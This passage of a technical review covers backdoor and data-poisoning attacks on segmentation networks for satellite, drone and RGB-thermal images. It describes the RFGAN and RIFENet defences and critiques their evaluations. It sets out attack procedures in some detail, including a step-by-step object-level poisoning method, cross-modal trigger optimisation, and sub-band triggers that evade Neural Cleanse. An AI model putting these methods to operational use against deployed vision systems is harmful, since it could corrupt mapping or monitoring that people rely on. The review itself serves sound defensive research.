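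Bishoff and colleagues calculate their reported mean IoU by pooling all pixels instead of averaging over classes. Each mislabelled pixel then counts once as missing from its true class and once as wrongly added to another. A pixel accuracy of $a$ therefore always gives an IoU of $a/(2-a)$, so the IoU adds no information about rare classes. For the unpoisoned colour network, an accuracy of 86.5% gives an IoU of 76.2%, and the published value is 76.1%.

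On clean tiles, the networks poisoned with the line or the square had a pixel accuracy of about 91%, roughly five points higher than the unpoisoned networks. Bishoff and colleagues remark that the victim would think the model had improved. Retraining the unpoisoned colour network from different starting weights changed its accuracy by only about 0.1 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The false masks are also unlikely to have caused it. The two scores may come from different test tiles, for instance because the attack requires tiles with foliage. The texture attack left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

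The near-infrared-only row is the most informative about whether extra bands help. That network learned to respond to the black square, so the square must have been black in near-infrared too, which means the attacker edited every band the network received. Bishoff and colleagues did not test a trigger confined to visible light, the case where an extra band is most likely to help.

### How much the networks use near-infrared

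A companion study from the same laboratory gives some idea of what would happen in that case. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks*, measured how much unpoisoned networks rely on each band. They gave every test image the near-infrared band of another, randomly chosen image and calculated the relative loss of accuracy:

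$$PS_{NIR} = \frac{Acc(\mathcal{D}) - Acc(\mathcal{D}_{NIR,\sigma})}{Acc(\mathcal{D})}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the test set and $\mathcal{D}_{NIR,\sigma}$ is the same set with the near-infrared bands shuffled. For example, if the IoU fell from 0.54 to 0.50, the score would be 0.07. A network that did not use the near-infrared bands would score zero.

On US3D, both fusion designs relied mainly on colour, late fusion more so than early fusion. Adding noise, blur or simulated weather to the colour bands alone did almost as much damage as adding them to all bands. Godfrey and colleagues trained only one segmentation network per design, so the difference between the two designs is uncertain. The difference was also reversed in their aircraft classification networks, where late fusion used near-infrared more than early fusion did.

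A trigger in the colour bands would therefore probably work on these fusion networks too. The networks still receive the colour bands, and they can't use an unaltered near-infrared band in place of the trigger, because it doesn't show which tiles the attacker poisoned.

### A trigger in only some of the bands

*Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery* (Islam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines how extra bands could help an attacker. It uses EuroSAT, a scene classification dataset of 27,000 small satellite images with 13 bands. The attacker controls the training and wants the model to label every image with a white square as "river".

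To choose the bands for the square, Islam and colleagues fed a clean network one band at a time, with the others set to zero, and mapped how strongly each part of the image supported "river". They found six important bands: red, green, blue, two narrow bands between red and near-infrared, and one for detecting cirrus clouds. They planted the trigger in these six and, for comparison, in the less important bands, which include near-infrared and short-wave infrared. A person viewing the image in ordinary colours would not see a trigger in the less important bands.

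In one example, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a much larger trigger for a 9 × 9 pixel square in only the important bands than for a square in all 13 bands. Its anomaly index stayed below the detection threshold of 2. Islam and colleagues attribute this to Neural Cleanse's assumption that a trigger is present in every band.

The attack requires access to the image files, because the square would be 90 m wide on the ground in the sharpest bands and the cirrus band hardly shows the ground.

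### One car at a time in colour and thermal images

Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization*, attacked networks that receive a colour image and a thermal image of the same scene. Their Object-level Backdoor Attack (OBA) affects only the object that carries the trigger, such as a single car, whereas one trigger in the influencer attack makes the network mislabel all the cars in view. Zhang and colleagues also studied attacks on single objects in 2026.

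To poison a pair of images, the attacker takes these steps:

1. List the cars in the scene and discard any whose area is less than twice that of the trigger.
2. Pick one of the remaining cars at random and find its centre.
3. Paste the trigger there, with one pattern in the colour image and another in the thermal image.
4. Change the mask to $\hat{Y} = (1-M)\times Y + M \times y_{tgt}$, where $M$ is 1 on the pixels of that car and 0 everywhere else.

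The other cars keep their correct labels, so a network that relabelled every car would fit the training data badly.

The attacker computes the two patterns together before poisoning anything. Starting from random noise, the attacker uses a clean network $S$ to solve

$$\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\mathcal{L}_{seg}(S(o\oplus T),\, Y^{o}_{tgt})\big]$$

where $T$ is the pair of patterns, $o$ a car from the training set, $\oplus$ the pasting of the trigger and $Y^{o}_{tgt}$ a mask that gives the whole car the target class. At each step, the attacker changes both patterns slightly in the direction that lowers this shared loss. The colour pattern can take any form, but the thermal one must be a checkerboard of 8 × 8 black or white cells. Jiao and colleagues chose the checkerboard because someone could build it from simple heating devices or cooling materials, though they report no test with a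 real object.

They tested the attack on one network, EAEFNet, with two datasets. FMB has 1,220 training and 280 test pairs of city street images, some taken in fog, rain or poor light. MFNet, collected for self-driving cars, has 784 training and 393 test pairs. Both datasets show street scenes, so the attack was not tested on aerial images. The target class was "sign" in FMB and "bump" in MFNet. The table gives the ASR, counted only on the car that carries the trigger, at three poisoning rates.

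| Trigger | FMB, 1% | FMB, 5% | FMB, 10% | MFNet, 1% | MFNet, 5% | MFNet, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty, in grey for the thermal image | 34.1% | 65.5% | 79.2% | 31.2% | 81.4% | 88.9% |
| Optimised pair | 68.5% | 86.6% | 87.5% | 39.1% | 85.1% | 86.0% |
| Optimised pair, almost transparent | 24.7% | 85.1% | 87.6% | 23.4% | 81.0% | 85.8% |

Optimising the trigger helped most on FMB at low poisoning rates. On MFNet at a 10% poisoning rate, the cartoon trigger did slightly better than the optimised one. An attacker with enough poisoned images can therefore backdoor a network that uses thermal input without designing a trigger specifically for the thermal band.

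Jiao and colleagues also tested the optimised trigger on an unpoisoned network, where its attack success rate (ASR) on FMB was 9.0%. Most of the trigger's success therefore comes from the poisoning, even though the attacker designed its patterns to fool a clean network.

The evidence that other cars keep their labels is mainly example images. With the attacked car left out, mIoU on triggered FMB images was 1.7 to 3.2 points lower than on clean images. The gap was 1.8 points for the unpoisoned network, so the trigger can't have changed much else. Clean mIoU was 49.8% without poisoning and about 45% with it, a loss an owner might notice. The loss was nearly the same at poisoning rates of 1% and 10%, which suggests that some other difference in training caused part of it.

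Jiao and colleagues varied the visibility of both the colour and the thermal pattern from 10% to 100% and found that colour had the dominant effect. A finer checkerboard brought no improvement, with an ASR of 86.6% for 8 × 8 cells and 82.2% for 35 × 35. They never removed either pattern completely, so they too left open whether a trigger in visible light alone would work, though the dominance of colour suggests that it probably would.

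Cars in aerial images are often too small for this attack. A car in Vaihingen covers about 1,000 pixels, which is enough for a 15-pixel trigger (ASR of 78% on FMB) but not for the 45-pixel trigger used in the main experiments. At 0.3 m per pixel, a car covers only about 90 pixels, too few for either trigger. Buildings are more suitable. At the same resolution, the 15-pixel trigger would be 4.5 m wide and need a roof of at least 40 m², so an attacker might be able to make a network mislabel one chosen house.

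### Comparing bands instead of merging them

Near-infrared and thermal bands give a model little protection against an attacker who can edit every band. Bishoff and colleagues showed this for near-infrared in satellite images, and Jiao and colleagues showed it for thermal images of streets. Their experiments are weaker evidence about an attacker who can only put up a printed picture, because all their triggers were present in every band.

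Both groups gave the extra band to the network. A defender could instead run a separate network on near-infrared alone and inspect the places where it disagrees with the colour network. The near-infrared network can't respond to a trigger confined to visible light, and in Bishoff and colleagues' test without an attack it was only 0.3 points less accurate than the colour network. But it would still learn from the falsified masks, and so might make more mistakes on ordinary images. The two networks would also disagree for harmless reasons, so the comparison would need testing before use.

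These segmentation experiments have not tested thermal imaging from above, short-wave infrared cameras, or hyperspectral cameras, which record hundreds of narrow bands. A drone's thermal camera could resolve a checkerboard on a roof, but the Landsat 8 satellite's thermal sensor, with pixels of 100 m, could not. Bishoff and colleagues left further bands and the lidar data in US3D to future work. For radar, *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) tests a backdoor defence on the MSTAR and OpenSARShip datasets, but its networks identify single vehicles or ships rather than label whole scenes.

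## A defence built on global and edge features: RFGAN, May 2023

Dräger and colleagues left defences against their wavelet attack to future work. Six months later, a Chinese research group published one in *Robust Feature-Guided Generative Adversarial Network for Aerial Image Semantic Segmentation*. The group designed its network, RFGAN, to resist backdoors whatever trigger the attacker uses. It also claimed to be the first to introduce backdoor attacks to aerial segmentation, although the paper's reference list includes the wavelet attack.

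### Making the network blind to the trigger

The defences for image classifiers begin by searching for the trigger, the poisoned training images or the neurons that implement the backdoor. A feature-based defence skips this search. The owner trains on the unfiltered suspect data, but uses a network that relies on robust features. These are image properties, such as edges or the overall layout of a scene, that a trigger supposedly cannot disturb.

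The same group explained why it prefers this approach in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Aerial Image Semantic Segmentation*, published a month after RFGAN. In the group's view, the usual alternative is adversarial training, in which the defender creates attacked samples with known methods and adds them to the training set. This takes extra computation and may not help against an attack the defender did not anticipate. With a network that does not respond to triggers, the defender would not need to create these samples or guess the attack.

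If the approach works, the false masks become ordinary labelling errors. Suppose an attacker stamps a white square on 10% of the images that show cars and labels the cars in them as road. A network that cannot detect the square cannot distinguish the stamped images from the others, so a tenth of the cars appear to be mislabelled at random. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the network gives car pixels a probability of 0.9 for car and 0.1 for road. Each pixel receives its most probable class, so the network still labels cars as cars, with or without the square. This holds as long as the attacker has relabelled fewer than half of the car pixels.

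The false labels can still lower accuracy on every image, as they did when WaNet failed to plant a backdoor in Dräger and colleagues' scene classifiers. The argument also holds only if the network cannot detect the trigger at all. If the network can detect even a trace of the trigger, it will learn to use that trace during training, because the trace predicts the false labels.

### Features borrowed from work on adversarial examples

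The group had first used robust features against adversarial examples. Their global feature attention network, also from 2023, links distant parts of an aerial image so that noise in single pixels affects the labels less.

In the same year the group built RFENet to resist adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that an attacker pastes into an image to mislead a finished network. RFENet combines four kinds of features:

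- local features, from filters with a small receptive field, so that a patch affects only nearby positions;
- semantic features, from attention across positions and channels;
- boundary features, from Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges of a given width and direction;
- global features, from comparisons between every pair of positions.

The group added these features one after another to a DeepLabV3 network and tested each version on UAVid images with a patch. Mean pixel accuracy rose from about 22% to 43%, 64%, 80% and 87%. However, the last feature works against the first, because comparing all positions lets the patch's influence spread again after the small receptive field has confined it.

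RFGAN also has a close precursor from outside the group, *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness* (2021), which the RFGAN paper cites. The 2021 paper tested two ways of making a network rely on shapes. EdgeNetRob extracts the edges of an image and trains a network on them alone. EdgeGANRob also uses a generative network to fill in the missing texture, then passes the resulting image to the next network. Because standard edge detectors react to small disturbances, the paper also introduced a more robust version of the Canny edge detector.

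*Learnable edge detectors can make deep convolutional neural networks more robust* provides evidence that edges withstand adversarial noise. The study added a branch to VGG16 that reduces an image to binary edge features. These features were almost the same on photographs with adversarial noise as on the clean originals, and no pixels differed in pictures of a ladybird and a sock.

Results on adversarial examples don't show that edge or global features will stop a backdoor, which is a harder test of the same idea. An attacker who adds adversarial noise to an image can only exploit what the trained network already responds to, while a poisoner can influence what the network learns to respond to and can use a trigger much stronger than faint noise.

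### How RFGAN processes an image

RFGAN has two feature extractors, a generator and a discriminator. The extractors filter the image, and the generator uses the filtered features to produce a version of it that should be free of the trigger. The generator and discriminator form a generative adversarial network (GAN), which also segments the image.

The robust global feature extractor (RobGF) captures how the parts of a scene relate to each other. The usual tool for this is attention, and the RFGAN paper cites several forms of it. In the basic form, the network computes a new description $z_i$ of each position $i$ as a weighted sum over all positions $j$:

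$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

Here $v_j$ describes position $j$, and the weight $a_{ij}$ grows with the match between $q_i$ and $k_j$, two lists of numbers that the network also computes from the image. If all weights are equal, a trigger that covers 12 of the 2,048 positions in a 64 × 32 grid contributes only 0.6% of the sum. This small share is the argument for considering global features robust.

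But the network learns the weights. If training raises the match for the trigger's positions by 6, each of them counts about 400 times as much as any other position, and together they make up 70% of the sum. Training on the falsified masks pushes the network towards such weights. Lan and colleagues also found the attention-based SegFormer easier to backdoor than DeepLabV3, which is evidence against relying on attention. Some triggers are also global. *Color Backdoor* (2023) shifts the colour of every pixel by the same amount, and averaging over the image does not remove that shift.

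The robust edge feature extractor (RobEF) keeps the outlines of objects. The Sobel operator, an edge filter that the RFGAN paper also cites, shows what such a step can remove. To find vertical edges, it multiplies each 3 × 3 block of pixels by

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and adds up the results. At the border between a road of brightness 100 and a roof of brightness 180, the sum is 4 × 80 = 320. Noise of up to 4 brightness levels per pixel can change it by at most 32. If the extractor keeps only responses above 100, the roof's outline stays and the noise on the road disappears.

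The four attacks that the group tested leave different traces in such an edge map:

- A white square, as in BadNets, has a response of 620 against the road, so its outline is stronger than the roof's.
- The black line that Li and colleagues used in their hidden backdoor attack (HBA) also has sharp borders.
- WaNet's warp moves edges by about half a pixel on average, which a coarse edge map may hardly register.
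- WABA with a nearly uniform trigger and $\alpha = 0.4$ can reduce the roof's response from 320 to 192, still enough to keep the outline. Edges with a response between 100 and 167 could drop out, and the network might learn to recognise their absence.

Edge extraction should therefore protect a network better against warped and blended images than against stamped ones.

### Regenerating the image

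A lawn and a car park can have the same outline, so a network given only edges would lose accuracy on ordinary images. RFGAN's generator therefore produces a complete image from the robust features. In a GAN, the generator trains against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones.

Because features of a given image guide the generator, RFGAN belongs to the conditional GANs. With $r$ for the features of an image $x$, and $G(r)$ for the image that the generator makes from them, the standard loss for such a network is

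$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(r,x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-D(r,G(r))\big)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\|x-G(r)\|_1$$

The discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that an image is real. It raises the first two terms by classifying images correctly, and the generator lowers the second by producing images that $D$ classifies as real. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the generated image close to the original. To produce label maps, a network like RFGAN also needs a segmentation loss, usually the cross-entropy between its output and the masks.

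This loss rewards the generator for imitating the images the defender supplies as real. If those come from the poisoned training set, some of them contain the trigger. Where the edge features still show the outline of a white square, a generator that reproduces its training images well will restore the square. Training only on trustworthy images would not teach the generator to do this, but the victim of a poisoned dataset may not have a clean collection.

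### Tests on UAVid and Semantic Drone

The group tested RFGAN on two sets of drone images. They used BadNets and HBA on UAVid, and WaNet and WABA on Semantic Drone. They ran all-to-one and one-to-one versions of each attack. Dräger and colleagues had used WABA to shift every class to the next one, so the group must have combined WABA's trigger with different false masks.

For each test, the paper lists accuracy scores with the suffixes B and A, which most likely stand for benign and attacked test images. An unpoisoned network has the same B scores in the all-to-one and one-to-one tests, as expected on clean images, but different A scores. The A scores must be measured against the true masks, because HFGNet (a segmentation network without a defence) reached an A score of 83% in the all-to-one test without any poisoning. That score would be very unlikely against masks that give every pixel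 the same class.

The table compares HFGNet and RFGAN on UAVid under the all-to-one attacks, with B read as clean images and A as triggered ones.

| Network and attack | PA, clean images | PA, triggered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFGNet, no attack | 91.75% | 83.17% | 0 |
| HFGNet, BadNets | 73.67% | 34.05% | 78.92% |
| HFGNet, HBA | 35.61% | 22.98% | 88.26% |
| RFGAN, no attack | 95.81% | 92.34% | 0 |
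| RFGAN, BadNets | 94.68% | 89.57% | 5.86% |
| RFGAN, HBA | 92.54% | 93.17% | 4.52% |

BadNets had an attack success rate of 78.92% on HFGNet and 5.86% on RFGAN. On clean images, RFGAN lost about one point of pixel accuracy, while HFGNet's accuracy dropped sharply, which is unusual for a backdoor attack.

RFGAN did similarly well in the other tests. The next table gives the range of scores for five ordinary segmentation networks in each test, followed by RFGAN's score. The Semantic Drone tests used a different set of five networks from the UAVid tests.

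| Dataset and attack | ASR, five networks | ASR, RFGAN | PA on triggered images, five networks | PA on triggered images, RFGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAVid, BadNets all-to-one | 52.8–82.2% | 5.9% | 25.7–34.1% | 89.6% |
| UAVid, BadNets one-to-one | 63.7–88.0% | 7.8% | 23.0–29.8% | 91.6% |
| UAVid, HBA all-to-one | 48.9–88.3% | 4.5% | 15.4–23.0% | 93.2% |
| UAVid, HBA one-to-one | 71.6–81.7% | 7.0% | 11.4–19.5% | 90.5% |
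| Semantic Drone, WaNet all-to-one | 59.9–80.1% | 3.3% | 26.7–43.0% | 88.0% |
| Semantic Drone, WaNet one-to-one | 59.4–84.0% | 2.9% | 22.5–39.8% | 84.4% |
| Semantic Drone, WABA all-to-one | 62.8–75.4% | 2.9% | 11.6–22.1% | 87.2% |
| Semantic Drone, WABA one-to-one | 68.5–81.3% | 3.7% | 10.6–19.8% | 83.0% |

RFGAN was also the most accurate network on clean images, with an mIoU of 79.9% on UAVid and 77.3% on Semantic Drone, compared with 76.8% and 68.2% for the next best network. This is surprising because RFGAN discards part of the image before segmenting it. The generator may restore what the extractors remove, or RFGAN may be more accurate for other reasons, such as its size.

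The ASR here doesn't count all misclassified pixels, as Dräger and colleagues' ASR does. By their count, HFGNet's score under BadNets would be 100% minus its 34.05% pixel accuracy, or about 66%, whereas the paper lists 78.92%. The same subtraction allows a rough comparison between the two studies:

| Attack | Wrong pixels in triggered Vaihingen images, Dräger and colleagues | Wrong pixels in triggered drone images, ordinary networks, all-to-one |
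|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 16–19% | 66–74% (UAVid) |
| WaNet | 33–58% | 57–73% (Semantic Drone) |
| WABA | 85–87% | 78–88% (Semantic Drone) |

WABA did about equally well in both studies, but BadNets did far more damage on the drone images. An all-to-one attack is easier to learn than one that assigns each class a different wrong label, which may explain some of the difference.

On UAVid, BadNets had a higher ASR on all five ordinary networks when it changed a single class than when it changed all of them. Li and colleagues found the opposite with their black-line trigger. The choice of classes may explain the difference, since a building in a drone image is easier to find than a person in an indoor scene.

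### All four attacks on both datasets

The group also compared RFGAN with all ten ordinary networks under all four attacks on both datasets. The measure is probably mean pixel accuracy, because the scores without an attack are mostly one or two points below the pixel accuracies in the main tests.

| Test images | UAVid, ten networks | UAVid, RFGAN | Semantic Drone, ten networks | Semantic Drone, RFGAN |
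|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.1–91.1% | 94.7% | 76.6–87.6% | 91.3% |
| BadNets | 25.8–36.8% | 85.7% | 22.4–31.3% | 84.2% |
| HBA | 16.3–25.6% | 92.3% | 14.6–23.8% | 89.7% |
| WaNet | 23.1–29.0% | 87.9% | 20.4–29.7% | 88.5% |
| WABA | 16.3–23.6% | 89.0% | 12.6–21.5% | 87.7% |

BadNets lowered RFGAN's accuracy the most on both datasets, by nine points on UAVid and seven on Semantic Drone. This fits the expectation that edge features protect least against stamped patterns. HBA did the least damage on both datasets, which is harder to reconcile with that expectation if the group used a black line like Li and colleagues', because the line's sharp borders should also have passed through the edge extractor.

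Even for BadNets, RFGAN's loss is small compared with that of the ordinary networks. An edge extractor that keeps strong outlines can't explain this alone, so some other part of RFGAN would have to suppress the square. The generator might do this by leaving out shapes that rarely occur in aerial scenes.

### What each part contributes

The group ran an ablation test to measure how much each extractor contributed, removing parts of the system and comparing the results. Every version kept the generator and discriminator.

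| Version | UAVid, all-to-one | UAVid, one-to-one | Semantic Drone, all-to-one | Semantic Drone, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and discriminator only | 33.82 | 28.97 | 31.56 | 26.14 |
| With global features | 62.73 | 59.34 | 55.65 | 57.06 |
| With edge features | 75.42 | 72.58 | 70.38 | 69.53 |
| With both | 88.75 | 86.75 | 84.61 | 83.42 |

These figures are probably pixel accuracy or mean pixel accuracy on triggered images, in percent. They can't be attack success rates, because they rise as the defence improves. They are also too high for mIoU, which never exceeded 80% for the complete RFGAN in the main tests.

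The generator and discriminator gave no visible protection by themselves. They scored 33.82% (first column), about the same as the ordinary networks on triggered UAVid images under BadNets. If the generator can leave out the trigger, that ability must therefore depend on the features it receives.

In every column, edge features raised the score by 12 to 15 points more than global features did. Adding global features to a version that already had edge features raised the score by 13 to 14 points, about half of what global features added on their own.

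The benefit of global features is hard to reconcile with the main tests. All five ordinary networks on Semantic Drone (WiCoNet, CGSwin, TransFCN, GLSANet and CTMFNet) use self-attention or a Transformer, a network built from attention layers, and the attacks succeeded on all of them, so access to wide context is evidently not enough. If RFGAN's global extractor does protect the network, some difference from ordinary attention must be responsible. Replacing the extractor with a standard attention layer would test this directly.

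The ablation also leaves open whether RFGAN needs its generator, since no version segments the extracted features directly. A test of this could follow EdgeNetRob, which trains on edges without regenerating the image. If direct segmentation worked as well, a defender could use a much simpler network and avoid GAN training, which is often unstable.

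## A defence that strengthens texture, structure and global features: RIFENet, June 2023

A month after RFGAN, the same group published a defence that needs no generator. *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Aerial Image Semantic Segmentation* describes the robust invariant feature enhancement network (RIFENet), which segments the suspect image directly. Its four modules give more weight to features that the group believes poisoning can barely affect. The group had tested RFGAN on backdoors, but it tested RIFENet on attacks that use no trigger and aim to make a model worse at every class.

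### The texture module

RIFENet's encoder is VGG16, which turns the image into a series of increasingly coarse grids, each with many channels, one per filter. After every encoder layer, a texture module and a structure module reweight the filters' responses. A global module connects the encoder to the decoder, which uses a fusion module to combine grids of different sizes.

The texture module derives two sets of channels from its input. A filter with a small receptive field yields $X_1$, which keeps local detail, and a pooling step over the whole grid yields $X_2$. The module then multiplies each value in $X_1$ by a weight between 0 and 1:

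$$\tilde{X}_1 = \sigma\big(\mathrm{BN}(K_{1\times 1} X_1)\big) \odot X_1$$

Here $K_{1\times 1}$ is a filter that mixes the channels at a single position, BN brings its output into a standard range, and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the sigmoid function. The module keeps 88% of the value where BN returns 2 and 12% where it returns −2. A further step combines the average and the maximum over the channels.

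The other set, $X_2$, goes into a Swin Transformer, which divides the grid into square windows and compares all positions within a window:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}} + B\right)V$$

This is the attention formula given for RFGAN, written in matrix form, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the lists $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$, and $d$ is the length of $q_i$. The learned term $B$ raises or lowers the weight between two positions based on their relative location. The next layer shifts the windows so that information can cross their borders. Finally, the module joins the results from $X_1$ and $X_2$ and passes them through another block of filters.

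The pooling step in this description is puzzling, because pooling over the whole grid normally leaves a single value per channel. If the module copies that value to every position, all positions are identical and the transformer has nothing to compare. A reader could check the group's published code to see how the module avoids this.

The group gives two reasons why poisoning should not disturb texture. A texture such as grass is irregular up close but regular over a larger area, and it stays the same when the image is rotated. The group infers strong resistance to adversarial noise from the second property. But the module does not enforce that property, because its filters and the term $B$ can both treat a neighbour on the left differently from one above. Attackers also do not need to rotate anything. Bishoff and colleagues planted a backdoor by pasting foliage over buildings, which replaces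 one texture with another.

### The structure module

By structure the group means the contours of objects and the regions inside them. The structure module tries to find the rows, columns and channels that matter most. It passes its input $I$ through a block of filters $R$ and averages the result in three ways:

$$S^X_{c,i} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j} R(I)_{c,i,j}, \qquad S^Y_{c,j} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i} R(I)_{c,i,j}$$

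$$S^Z_{c} = \sigma\Big(K_{1\times 1}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} R(I)_{c,i,j}\Big)$$

The index $c$ stands for the channel, $i$ for the row and $j$ for the column. $S^X$ is thus an average for each row, $S^Y$ an average for each column, and $S^Z$ a weight for the channel as a whole. The module multiplies the row and column averages by the channel weight, mixes them with more filters and turns them into final weights $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. It then applies both to the original input:

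$$I'_{c,i,j} = I_{c,i,j} \cdot a_{c,i} \cdot b_{c,j}$$

This is a variant of coordinate attention, which averages only along rows and columns, and the group added the channel weight. In the published formula, however, $K_{1\times 1}$ ends with a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so at this step the module can at most halve a channel's averages, even if the channel responds only to the attacker's noise.

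The final weights can go lower, but they apply to entire rows and columns. Suppose an attacker has disturbed one position in a channel, and the module gives that position's row and column a weight of 0.1 each. The response there falls to 1% of its original value. If all the other weights are 1, the other responses in that row and column fall to 10%, including responses to any roofs and roads that the channel had detected.

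The group argues that structure is hard to tamper with because an attacker would have to reverse the gradient information of the original image. If "gradient information" means the changes in brightness at the edges of objects, this argument has the same limit as the one for RFGAN's edge features. It covers faint noise but not an attacker who adds new edges. The group also expects the module to disable hidden backdoor triggers, although none of the six attacks it tested contains one.

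### The global module

The global module combines fine detail from the early encoder layers with object information from the late ones. It starts with the finest grid, $P_1$, fuses it with $P_2$, then adds $P_3$ and $P_4$. At each stage, it averages the merged features and applies a sigmoid to get attention weights, which it uses to rebuild the finer features.

To line up grids of different sizes, the module assigns each position a pixel in the input image:

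$$f_x = \left\lfloor \frac{s}{2} \right\rfloor + x\,s, \qquad f_y = \left\lfloor \frac{s}{2} \right\rfloor + y\,s$$

The stride $s$ is the number of image pixels between neighbouring positions. With a stride of 8, position (3, 5) corresponds to pixel (28, 44), near the middle of the block of pixels that the position represents.

After this fusion, the module computes a summary of the whole scene and adds it to every position:

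$$A = \sum_{j=1}^{HW} \frac{\exp(w_k x_j)}{\sum_{m}\exp(w_k x_m)}\, x_j, \qquad C_i = x_i + w_v A$$

Here $x_j$ holds the features at position $j$, $w_k$ is a learned filter that scores each position, and $w_v$ adjusts the summary $A$ before the addition. All positions share one weighted average, which takes much less computation than the attention formula for RFGAN, where each position had its own.

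The group's first reason for trusting global features is that they tie each pixel to all related pixels in the image, so an attacker will struggle to construct a poisoned image that disturbs these features. As with RFGAN's attention, this protection fails if training gives a disturbed position a high score, because the module then adds the disturbance to every position in the grid.

Its other reason is that if an attacker mislabels a class of pixels, the error spreads to all related pixels during training, and the group expects the victim to notice the anomaly. RIFENet has no step that checks for it, so someone would have to look. The argument also doesn't apply to poisoned images with correct masks, which two of the group's six attacks use.

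### Fusion and the layered loss

The decoder has to combine coarse grids with fine ones. Its multi-resolution fusion module first brings them to matching sizes. It enlarges a grid by interpolation, or shrinks it with a method that smooths the values before dropping any. It then adds the coarse features $X_l$ to the fine features $X_h$, averages each channel over the whole grid, and uses these averages to compute two numbers per channel, $u_c$ and $v_c$. A softmax turns these into weights:

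$$\bar{X}_c = A_c X_{l,c} + B_c X_{h,c}, \qquad A_c = \frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c}+e^{v_c}}, \quad B_c = 1 - A_c$$

If $u_c = 1$ and $v_c = 0$, the output for that channel is 73% coarse and 27% fine features. The group expects this selection to strengthen the robust features and suppress the noise in poisoned images, but doesn't explain why the softmax would give robust features more weight. The smoothing may help more, because averaging four pixels halves random noise that is independent in each of them. An attacker who computes the noise can avoid this reduction by making it similar in neighbouring pixels.

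Training compares more than the final label map with the mask. The group divides the network into a shallow, a middle and a deep unit, each a matching pair of encoder and decoder layers, and calculates a cross-entropy loss for each. It adds another loss, $\mathcal{L}_{splice}$, for the output that joins all three:

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{splice} + (1-\lambda)\sum_{c\,\in\,\{s,m,d\}} \alpha_c\,\mathcal{L}_c$$

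The weights $\alpha_c$ determine how much each unit counts, and $\lambda$ balances the joined output against the separate ones. The paper doesn't list their values. The layered loss is meant to speed up training and improve results on new images. It doesn't protect against false labels, because every term compares the network's output with the same masks.

### Six attacks from other fields

The attacker in the RIFENet paper knows the network's structure and the training images, and poisons 30% of those images. The six attacks come from earlier papers, none of which dealt with segmentation.

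Two of the attacks keep the labels correct. The clean-label attack is the feature collision that Shafahi and colleagues used to make a network misclassify one chosen image. The transferable clean-label attack by Zhu has the same goal but does not require access to the victim's network. Its poisoned images surround the chosen image in feature space, so that the chosen image's features $\phi(x_t)$ are a weighted average of theirs:

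$$\phi(x_t) = \sum_{j} c_j\,\phi(x_p^{(j)}), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j c_j = 1$$

If images had only one feature, poisoned images with values of 2 and 6 would surround a target with a value of 5, since 5 = 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6. Any linear final layer that gives all the poisoned images the same label must also give that label to the target. The attacker looks for poisoned images that surround the target on several substitute networks at once, hoping that they will also surround it on the victim's network. Zhu reports success rates of over 50% with 1% of the training set poisoned.

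The back-gradient attack aims at general damage. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, look for the poisoned data $\mathcal{D}_c$ that make a trained model $\hat{w}$ as inaccurate as possible on clean validation data:

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_c}\; L(\mathcal{D}_{val}, \hat{w}) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{w} \in \arg\min_{w}\, \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{tr}\cup\mathcal{D}_c,\, w)$$

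The second part is ordinary training, so the attacker has to know how a small change to a poisoned example would alter the result of training. The attack trains a model for a limited number of steps and then retraces them in reverse, so it doesn't need to store every intermediate state. On handwritten digits, poisoning less than 6% of the training set almost doubled the error of a simple linear classifier.

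*Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) presents a faster way to produce poisoned data. The attack trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to make poisoned examples, using the victim model's loss on normal data as feedback. It was up to 239 times faster than estimating each pixel's effect separately, but did slightly less damage.

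The feature selection attack comes from *Data poisoning against information-theoretic feature selection* (Liu and Ditzler, 2021). It targets a step before training, in which a program keeps the data columns that carry the most information about the label. The poisoned data make the program choose the wrong columns. A segmentation network has no such step, so the RIFENet group must have adapted the attack.

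In 2022, Zheng, Chan and colleagues published a concealed poisoning attack meant, according to the paper's title, to reduce a network's robustness against adversarial examples. *Deferred Poisoning* (2024) describes a later attack that also makes the trained model more vulnerable. The damage from such an attack would appear mainly when someone also alters the test images.

The paper tests all six attacks in their untargeted form, where the attacker tries to cause any wrong label. It also claims to defend against targeted attacks, but doesn't test any.

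### Data and training

The experiments used two of the drone datasets, UDD and UAVid.

| Dataset | Training images | Validation images | Test images | Poisoned at a 30% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDD | 145 | 20 | 40 | about 44 |
| UAVid | 210 | 30 | 60 | 63 |

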